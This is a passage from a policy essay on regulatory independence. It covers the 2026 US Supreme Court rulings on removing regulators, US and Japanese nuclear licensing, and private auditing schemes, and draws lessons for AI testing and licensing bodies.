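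Outsiders can test a model more easily after release, but by then the developer has decided that it is safe enough to sell. They usually get the version with its safeguards on, so they may not be able to reproduce what a government institute found. The main exception is models whose weights anyone can download, since researchers can run the same tests on the same files. For other models, if an institute stops reporting, there may be nobody who can provide independent results the way PriceStats did for Argentine inflation.

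An AI institute could get closer to INPE's position if developers had to give a second, independent tester the same access and keep a copy of each tested model. A duty to publish by a fixed date would also help, because a missing report would be easier to notice. Critics noticed INDEC's postponement in 2026 at once because it had announced the date months in advance. A halt like the one in CAISI's reports is easier to overlook when no report has a due date. A deadline would not guarantee honest results, though, since Argentina's government published false figures on time for years.

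## The United States: the end of job protection for regulators

The labour statistics commissioner whom President Trump dismissed in August 2025 had no legal protection against dismissal, but members of many US regulatory commissions did, and their independence rested on it for most of a century. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission and probably at most agencies that enforce the law against private companies. The same rule would apply to a future AI regulator with real powers.

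### The commission model

Congress created the first of these agencies, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate railroads. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, dates from 1914 and has the typical design. The president nominates five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Their seven-year terms end in different years, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Under the statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

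Staggered terms and party limits depend on for-cause protection to work. Because terms are staggered, a new president inherits commissioners chosen by a predecessor, and the party limit keeps some seats out of the president's party. But a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can immediately remove the inherited members and those from the other party.

The model's legal basis was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, but it ruled unanimously that the FTC was different because its work was "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and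 only assisted the courts and Congress. Roosevelt was furious, and one of his advisers later suggested the decision may have been the main motive for his court-packing plan.

That description of the FTC was never very accurate, since the commission could already investigate companies, make rules and bring cases. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, although it upheld job protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. Chief Justice John Roberts later wrote two opinions that refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor*. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the SEC's own commissioners had similar protection. The Court struck down this double layer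 of protection. *Seila Law* (2020) ended for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by putting a commission in charge instead, but his opinion in a case six years later ruled out that solution.

### What the Court decided in June 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned after Trump named a new chair, as is customary. In March he dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged no misconduct. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, sued and won in the district court, because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same clause for the same agency. The Supreme Court kept her out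 of office while it considered the case, then ruled against her by six votes to three.

Roberts began from the constitutional text, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out the laws alone, so other officials use that power on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that the president can be responsible for them only if he can remove them. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first government departments and treated removal as the president's power. In his view, the FTC plainly used executive power because it wrote binding rules, decided cases in-house and sued companies in federal court. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

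Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and leaves the creation of offices to Congress. On her reading, the first Congress had settled whether presidents could remove officials without the Senate's consent, but not whether a law could limit the reasons for removal. More than a dozen presidents had since accepted such limits. The majority replied that being common did not make these limits constitutional.

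The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions without cause. Trump had already dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection. The dissent's list of affected agencies includes those responsible for energy markets, dangerous consumer products, chemical accidents and nuclear power.

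The Supreme Court struck down the protection but left the FTC's powers intact, which worried Justice Neil Gorsuch, although he had joined the majority. He pointed out that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but perhaps not a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution by a third. Congress would also struggle to take the powers back. It granted them by simple majority, but if the president vetoed their repeal, it would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

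### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Cook's fourteen-year term runs to 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency publicly accused her of having committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Within half an hour Trump wrote on social media that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he tried to dismiss her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

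Roberts also wrote this opinion, for a five-to-four majority. It held that courts can review whether a president has sufficient cause to remove a governor and can keep the governor in office during the lawsuit. Cause must be substantial, and judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the job. The Court ruled for Cook because Trump had not explained the evidence, told her how to respond or set a deadline. It did not decide whether the accusation against her met the standard for cause, and Trump may try to remove her again if he follows the procedure.

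The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently for historical reasons. Early Congresses chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States, in 1791 and 1816, and put them largely beyond the president's control. Alexander Hamilton warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a bank's credit. Roberts held that the modern central bank continues this tradition, although it is far more powerful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the question deserved more than a few paragraphs and saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

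An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same exception. The Congressional Research Service expects that courts may look for precedents from the founding era, and no early Congress created a body closely resembling an AI regulator. Hamilton's practical argument applies better to AI. A government facing an election may want to approve a risky model quickly, just as it may want low interest rates, and suspicion of interference would make safety tests less credible. Sotomayor asked why such reasoning should apply only to monetary policy, and the majority's answer rests almost entirely on history. Congress probably could not solve this problem by giving AI regulation to the Federal Reserve, because the Supreme Court declined to endorse giving the Fed powers remote from monetary policy.

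The FTC ruling itself offers a better argument, at least for a body that only tests and reports. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to enforce laws from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. An institute that tested models by agreement and reported to Congress might therefore keep for-cause protection. It would almost certainly lose that protection if it could refuse a licence. It is less clear what would happen if it could compel a developer to hand over a model, since that begins to look like enforcing the law against a private company.

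### The democratic objection

Roberts also made a democratic argument against independent regulators. They can do enormous harm or good. In 2025, for example, the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Voters who dislike a regulator's decisions cannot vote it out. If the president cannot remove it either, the president and the regulator can blame each other, and nobody has to answer for the result. When a president controls the executive branch, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

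Independent regulators are still subject to politics. Roberts argued that agencies freed from the president's control often become more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch added that Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. He was a former congressman whose main qualification was party loyalty, and he had close ties to a timber industry that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection would have kept him in office for five more years after voters had chosen Roosevelt's programme.

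This objection is especially strong for AI. A licensing body would decide how much danger the public should accept in return for new medicines, economic growth or a military advantage. Technical experts can estimate the danger but have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable. A president elected to speed up AI development, or to slow it down, could face a commission that the defeated side had appointed. Hungary also supports the objection, since Fidesz appointed media regulators to nine-year terms so that they could remain in office after it lost power.

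The best reply is that elected politicians created the protection by law, and a later Congress could repeal it. A legislature may reasonably decide that some decisions should not change with every election. Sotomayor described accountability as one of several constitutional values, along with stability and impartiality. Presidents also kept a good deal of influence under the old rules. They chose the FTC's chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

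Roberts's argument also depends on voters noticing what happens inside an agency, but few would connect an AI accident with the firing of a commissioner three years earlier. Under presidential control, voters know whom to blame, but they also need to know what went wrong, and an agency whose staff fear being fired is less likely to tell them.

The objection therefore seems strong against letting unelected officials set the goals of AI policy. It seems much weaker against protecting the people who test models and publish the results, because a president can be fully responsible for policy without being able to change those results.

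### What Congress can still do

Congress can no longer protect most commissioners from dismissal, but it can still set conditions for a commission to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. A partisan quorum would require members from outside the president's party to be present. The idea is associated with the legal scholars Nicholas Bednar and Brian Feinstein. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party, and the president dismisses the other two. An ordinary quorum of three would let the remaining members approve whatever the White House wanted, but a partisan quorum would prevent them from deciding anything until the Senate confirmed a new member from outside the party.

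A partisan quorum deters a president who needs the commission to act, but it helps one who wants it to stop. Mexico's government shut down its transparency institute by leaving three seats empty. The quorum's effect would depend on what the law allows when the commission is inactive. If releasing an advanced model is illegal without a licence, paralysis blocks every developer, and developers will press the president to fill the seats. If release is legal unless the commission objects, paralysis amounts to deregulation. A president could also nominate members of the other party who agree with the White House, or independents if the law permits them.

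The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 still generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules, consider comments and explain their decisions, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. These rules would make it hard for a new chair to scrap testing standards overnight or refuse a licence without evidence. Judges can also reject an obvious pretext, because, as the Supreme Court repeated in the Cook case, judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

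Courts help much less when an agency does nothing. The executive normally chooses which violations to pursue, and if nobody runs a safety test, a judge may have no decision to review. An agency can also give a plausible reason for a political decision, as Hungary's Media Council did when it forced Klubrádió off the air over late paperwork. The White House can influence the reasons agencies give, because in 2025 Trump extended its review of major regulations to many independent agencies.

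Civil service protection may matter more than either for a body that measures things. Brazil's forest data stayed reliable partly because the analysts kept their jobs after the government dismissed their director. US agencies can generally dismiss permanent staff only for reasons such as poor performance or misconduct, and the staff can appeal. But the law exempts jobs of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". In early 2026, the Trump administration used this exemption to issue the Schedule Policy/Career rule, which removes protection from what Gorsuch described as "tens of thousands" of additional positions, some in independent agencies. The exemption should not cover an engineer who only runs tests on AI models, but it could cover a manager who drafts safety standards or decides which risks to test.

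Federal employee unions have challenged the policy in court since Trump revived it by executive order in January 2025. *Slaughter* also left open whether Congress may protect civil servants at all. According to the dissent, the government's lawyer did not deny that his argument might reach career staff. The Congressional Research Service says civil servants' protection rests largely on nineteenth-century decisions, which the new ruling may have weakened. Kettl (2026), in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power*, suggests that the ruling may be only the start of a much broader reshaping of the executive branch.

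The board that hears many civil servants' appeals is itself vulnerable. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep a member of the board out of office while she fought her dismissal. Even if staff protection survives in full, it cannot prevent a hiring freeze or a smaller budget, or stop a new director from leaving reports unpublished.

Senate confirmation also remains available. It stopped Trump's first choice to run the labour statistics bureau, but senators can use it only to block a bad replacement, not to keep a good official in office.

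### An AI licensing commission after the ruling

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a US AI law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To get a licence, they would need to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The senators called for strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent industry capture, but did not specify how the body would stay independent of the president. At the time, copying the FTC's design was an obvious way to protect that independence.

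A body that set licence conditions, decided applications and punished violations would now count as executive for the same reasons as the FTC. If Congress gave its members for-cause protection, courts would probably strike down that clause and leave the licensing power in place. The president would then control which companies could release advanced models, even though Congress had voted for an independent commission. Congress could add a clause cancelling the licensing power if courts struck down the protection, but any developer that disliked licensing would then have a strong reason to challenge the protection.

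A licensing commission could still be useful if Congress wrote more of the rules itself. The law could set detailed criteria for approval, deadlines for decisions and a duty to publish the evidence. Congress could also separate testing from licensing. A protected institute would test models and report the results to Congress, and the president's appointees would then decide on the licence. They could still approve a dangerous model, but the evidence against it would be public and the president would be clearly responsible. This design fits Roberts's idea of accountability fairly well, though it depends on the untested argument that a body without enforcement powers can keep its protection.

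Congress could also give some oversight work to people outside the federal executive. Blumenthal and Hawley suggested letting state attorneys general share enforcement, and *Slaughter* does not put those officials under the president's control. They could sue a developer that a friendly federal commission had ignored, unless Congress later overrode their powers by law. Other proposals would have private auditors check developers. The president cannot dismiss these auditors, but the developers may be paying them.

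## Nuclear licensing in the United States and Japan

The licensing body that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed for AI would have had much the same powers as a nuclear regulator. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the applicant has to prove that the plant is safe. For most other products, the government has to show that a product is dangerous before it can stop a company from selling it.

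An application can run to 12,000 pages. NRC engineers check the calculations, ask the company questions and repeat some of the analysis. For a new reactor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel, also gives its opinion, and people living nearby can contest the application at a hearing. The NRC can then grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. Once a plant is running, the NRC inspects it and can order it to shut down.

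A company can't start a nuclear project until the NRC decides on its license, so it has a strong reason to answer every question. A testing institute such as CAISI has no such leverage over a developer that is free to release its model anyway. But a licensing authority can block a safe product just by working slowly.

### Separating promotion from safety

A 1954 US law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. In 1972 and 1973, the commission held hearings on emergency cooling, which is meant to keep a reactor's fuel from melting after a pipe breaks. Some government experts testified that they doubted the commission's safety criteria. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took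 over safety. The agency that took over promotion soon became part of the Department of Energy (DOE).

The split was meant to avoid a conflict of interest, as Camacho (2026) explains in *How the NRC lost its independence*. Officials who both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety want plants to open, and a safety problem discovered late threatens their own programme. After the split, the promoters had to convince a separate regulator. The split may also have biased the regulator against approving plants, since people blame a safety regulator for an accident but seldom for a reactor that was never built.

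### The NRC since 2024

Congress tried to correct that bias with the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to adopt a mission statement committing it to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Updating NRC Mission Statement* (2025). The old statement described the agency's work as licensing and regulating nuclear power to provide adequate protection. The new one, which the NRC (2025) announced in January of that year, says the agency protects the public "by enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

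Lyman (2024), in *“ADVANCE Act” Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety*, warned that Congress was about to erase fifty years of independent oversight. But Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, wrote in *Chair Hanson’s Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had made clear the agency's independence would not change. The Act's wording probably mattered little by itself, because the legal standard for a licence stayed the same, but it gave managers a reason to treat a long review as a failure.

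President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months, cut staff and shrink its advisory committee to the legal minimum. The NRC would have to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. It could pause these deadlines only if the applicant was at fault.

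The order enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants. A reactor is not automatically approved if the NRC misses a deadline. A reviewer who finds a problem in month seventeen can keep working on it, but the agency may have to absorb the cost.

Three weeks later, the White House told Hanson by e-mail that his position was "terminated effective immediately", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Hanson, a Democrat, had a term running to 2029 and for-cause protection, though that protection probably did not survive the *Slaughter* ruling a year later. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, objected, warning that arbitrary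 removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors.

Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who favoured faster licensing, left that summer, citing family reasons. Three people told Camacho that at an earlier White House meeting, the president's personnel director had made it clear to Caputo that the energy secretary was in charge. If they are right, the head of the department that promotes nuclear power had authority over the agency that regulates it.

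The NRC has also lost many staff since January 2025. Its workforce had grown from 2,686 in January 2022 to 2,885 on 19 January 2025, according to the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*. In May 2026, commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59 (Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). That is a net loss of 451, about 16 per cent of the January 2025 total. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by Congress's audit office, puts the net loss at about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC three new powers to recruit and reward staff. In two years the agency used only one of them, to pay 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses.

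Reviews have become faster all the same, and much of the improvement came before the order.

| Application | Review began | Review ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, licence to build and operate | 2008 | February 2012 | Nearly 4 years |
| NuScale's first small reactor, safety review of the design | March 2017 | August 2020 | About 3½ years |
| NuScale's larger version, design approval | July 2023 | May 2025 | Under 2 years |
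| TerraPower's Wyoming plant, safety review for a construction permit | May 2024 | December 2025 | About 18 months |

These cases are only roughly comparable, because NuScale's second design built on its first and TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate. An NRC official also says that AI tools have cut months off reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). A shorter review is therefore weak evidence that anyone skipped a check.

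### Was the old regime too slow?

Between 1954 and 1978 the US government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The executive order blames the regulator, which it says charged fees by the hour and guarded against remote risks without weighing the harms of going without nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels. NuScale put the cost of preparing its first application at more than $500 million.

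But licensing can't explain most of the gap. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies began building only four of them. Two, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened more than eleven years after getting their licences. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017. Camacho reports that safety advocates blame cheap natural gas, a lack of finance and other factors outside the NRC's control. One of these advocates, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the overhaul an experiment that would show whether regulation had really held the industry back. The case for the order still has some merit, because safety rules affect construction costs as well as approval times. Judi Greenwald, who runs a think tank that supports advanced reactors, said the NRC was already getting faster when the administration took office.

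The argument that the NRC's judgement is weakening rests more on who controls the agency than on how fast it works. A White House office now reviews the NRC's significant draft rules before the public sees them, and the president settles any disagreement. These reviews have sometimes slowed the NRC down. Its commissioners were ready to publish a draft fusion rule in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it the following February. DOE officials help steer the overhaul, and three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House.

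Ho Nieh, the second chair after Hanson, rejects this. "We make and we own our regulatory decisions," he told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, adding that the NRC would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. None of the officials Camacho quotes names a reactor that the NRC approved against its engineers' advice. However, the case for speed doesn't justify the president firing Hanson or the White House vetting draft rules in private, because the NRC could have shortened its reviews without either.

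The overhaul was well advanced but unfinished by December 2026, a month after the order's deadline for final rules. It covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds.

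In October the NRC also finalised a rule under which most contested hearings that open after it takes effect should finish in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the NRC issued a rule narrowing the advisory committee's work to new designs and significant safety issues. The November rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). It would end the committee's mandatory review of licence renewals, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026).

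### Japan before Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between posts in the ministry every few years, so someone inspecting reactors might soon be promoting them. A small Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check NISA's work, but it could only advise.

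On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Parliament set up an independent inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, that interviewed 1,167 people. Its July 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because it knew much more than they did.

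The inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant, but NISA had not made TEPCO act. Japan also tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006 and asked companies to recheck their old reactors, but TEPCO put off its final report until 2016, and NISA did not stop it. In the 1990s, regulators had decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, then asked the power companies to help write the justification.

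Fukushima Daiichi was properly licensed throughout. In February 2011, a month before the accident, NISA approved another ten years of operation for the plant's oldest reactor.

### Japan's authority since 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies in September 2012. It is formally attached to the environment ministry, but ministers cannot instruct its five members. The prime minister appoints the members to five-year terms with parliament's consent. A "no-return rule" bars staff from returning to government offices that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority also absorbed a technical organisation with several hundred specialists, which made it less dependent on the industry for expertise.

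The new safety standards of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority applied to old reactors as well as new ones, and a reactor had to meet them before restarting. This gave the authority a strong position, because nearly all of Japan's reactors were already shut. Fifteen had restarted by early 2026. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In 2024 it issued its first refusal under the new standards, to the Tsuruga 2 reactor, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

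In January 2026 the power company Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data that understated the possible shaking at its Hamaoka plant. The authority stopped its review of the plant, but it had broadly accepted the company's estimates in 2023 and learned of the problem from a tip-off. Even an independent regulator depends heavily on the applicant's honesty. It can also be slow, as the authority was when it took twelve years to review the Tomari 3 reactor.

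Some of the protections have weakened. A government guideline had ruled out members with recent ties to the industry, but in 2014 a new government ignored it and appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had recently been a director of an industry association. In 2022, former economy ministry officials held all three top posts in the authority's secretariat for the first time.

The biggest change came in 2023, when parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives out of the authority's own law. The economy ministry now approves operation beyond 40 years and can exclude time spent shut down from the 60-year maximum. The authority still checks old reactors for ageing at least once a decade. Its staff had discussed the change with the ministry in private before its members took it up. The members accepted it by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected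 that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it would not make reactors safer.

Overall, the new authority has been much tougher than NISA, and separating it from the economy ministry probably helped. But it also had two advantages that an AI regulator created before any disaster would not have. It began work just after a disaster, and nearly every reactor was shut at the time.

### Emptying a licensing regime

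A government that wants fewer refusals can keep the licence requirement and change the review behind it. Deadlines are the easiest change to defend because they can make both applicants and reviewers better organised. They become dangerous when reviewers run out of time or money to pursue a problem, and outsiders can't tell from a punctual decision whether this happened. Outsiders could check how many questions reviewers asked, which the NRC includes in its status reports, but a fall might just mean that applications had improved.

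Under **default approval**, an application succeeds if the regulator does not object in time. US merger law works roughly like this, since companies can usually complete a deal after a 30-day wait unless the government steps in. New reactors need explicit approval, but an existing reactor can keep running after its licence expires if its owner applied for renewal at least five years in advance. Indian Point 2, near New York City, ran this way for about five years before the NRC renewed its licence in 2018. When applications succeed by default, a hiring freeze at the regulator can be enough to get them all approved, with no written reasoning for critics to examine.

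**Exemptions** remove cases from the regulator's review. The executive order directed the NRC to consider "general licenses" for small reactors, which would let any company that met set conditions go ahead without a full individual review. An AI licensing law might exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. As training became more efficient, dangerous models could fall below that threshold without any change to the law. The regulator's approval and refusal figures would not show this, because they would exclude exempt models.

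A **narrower review** is even harder to spot, because a safety report covers what reviewers examined, and only a specialist will notice a missing topic. An NRC rule finalised in October 2026 lets companies cite an earlier DOE or military authorisation as evidence that a reactor's safety features work. They must still show that the design meets the NRC's requirements and address any differences from the reactor approved earlier. This could avoid pointless repetition, or it could carry another agency's mistake into a commercial licence. Murray and Kaptur, who oversee the NRC's budget, apparently couldn't tell which reviews and inspections it had postponed or narrowed to make time for the overhaul, and asked it to identify them.

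**Lost expertise** is only partly visible in staff totals, which don't show whether a retiree was the only person who understood a particular cooling system. The remaining staff can keep issuing licences at the same rate, perhaps with help from AI tools, while missing problems that a specialist would have caught. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it licensed.

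Safety records don't help much either, because serious accidents are rare. Fukushima Daiichi had been running for forty years when it failed. Written objections from a regulator's own engineers would give an earlier warning, and the NRC has formal procedures for filing them. Murray and Kaptur asked for every objection to the current overhaul, along with management's replies. These would be useful evidence, although a short list could mean either that the engineers agreed or that they were afraid to object.

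## Private auditors: who picks them and who pays

A president cannot dismiss a private auditor, and a private firm can pay AI specialists more than a government agency can. In most industries, however, the audited company picks and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to correct this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

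In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to cause heavy pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state pollution board. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

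These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The pollution board assumed the reports were inaccurate and hardly used them.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, they left 240 under the old rules and moved 233, picked at random, to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple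 of weeks.

In the second year, auditors' fees also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant $p$, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading $b_p$ from the auditor's reading $a_p$ and divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, $\sigma_p$. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two:

$$\Delta_p=\frac{a_p-b_p}{\sigma_p},\qquad \Delta_{\text{all}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{water}}+\Delta_{\text{air}}}{2}$$

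A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the remaining half 52,500, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to file such false reports, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the board kept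 its harshest penalties for the worst offenders and could now identify them.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all three at once: random assignment, central payment at a higher rate and repeat measurements. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it helped separately, but they had not randomised it. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, for instance, a lenient auditor will find clients even with frequent repeat measurements. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same results.

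A permanent version would also need someone to raise the money and assign the auditors, as the researchers did. Neither the factories nor the ministers had power over the researchers. A public office would normally do both jobs, and the industry or a later government could try to capture it.

### Credit ratings and aircraft certification

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Regulators relied on these ratings to decide what some banks and funds could safely hold. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. Of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year, 83 per cent later lost the rating.

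Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of the credit rating agencies' failure, but the fees probably mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to charge upfront, so they would be paid whatever rating they gave, but issuers still chose the agency.

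Boeing's 737 MAX had no outside auditor for much of its certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing selected those employees itself. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. This software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional inquiry later published a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents with FAA duties perceived potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new employee chosen to act on its behalf.

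The FAA had delegated so much that it knew too little about the software to catch the mistake. A government that left AI testing entirely to private firms could likewise end up with nobody on its staff able to tell a good audit from a bad one.

### A public inspector for private auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers the firms that audit US public companies, inspects samples of their work, roughly as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and can fine or bar them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) urged Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not.

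PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Firms have a strong reason to find out which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential inspection lists through former PCAOB staff and revised some of its files before the inspections. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

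Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee that funds the board and protects it from the yearly fight over federal spending. The board is much less protected from the president's appointees at the SEC, who appoint its members, approve its budget and, since the 2010 *Free Enterprise Fund* ruling, can dismiss its members at will. The SEC replaced the board's chair after each of the last three changes of president.

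In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, in a clause of a huge budget bill. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a conservative president, had proposed absorbing both the PCAOB and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, into the SEC. Supporters of the clause saw a separate body as duplication, which was also one of the Mexican government's arguments for abolishing its regulators. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the clause did not belong in a budget bill, and senators dropped it. The board survived because of a rule about budget bills, so a separate bill could still abolish it.

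### The AI schemes of 2026

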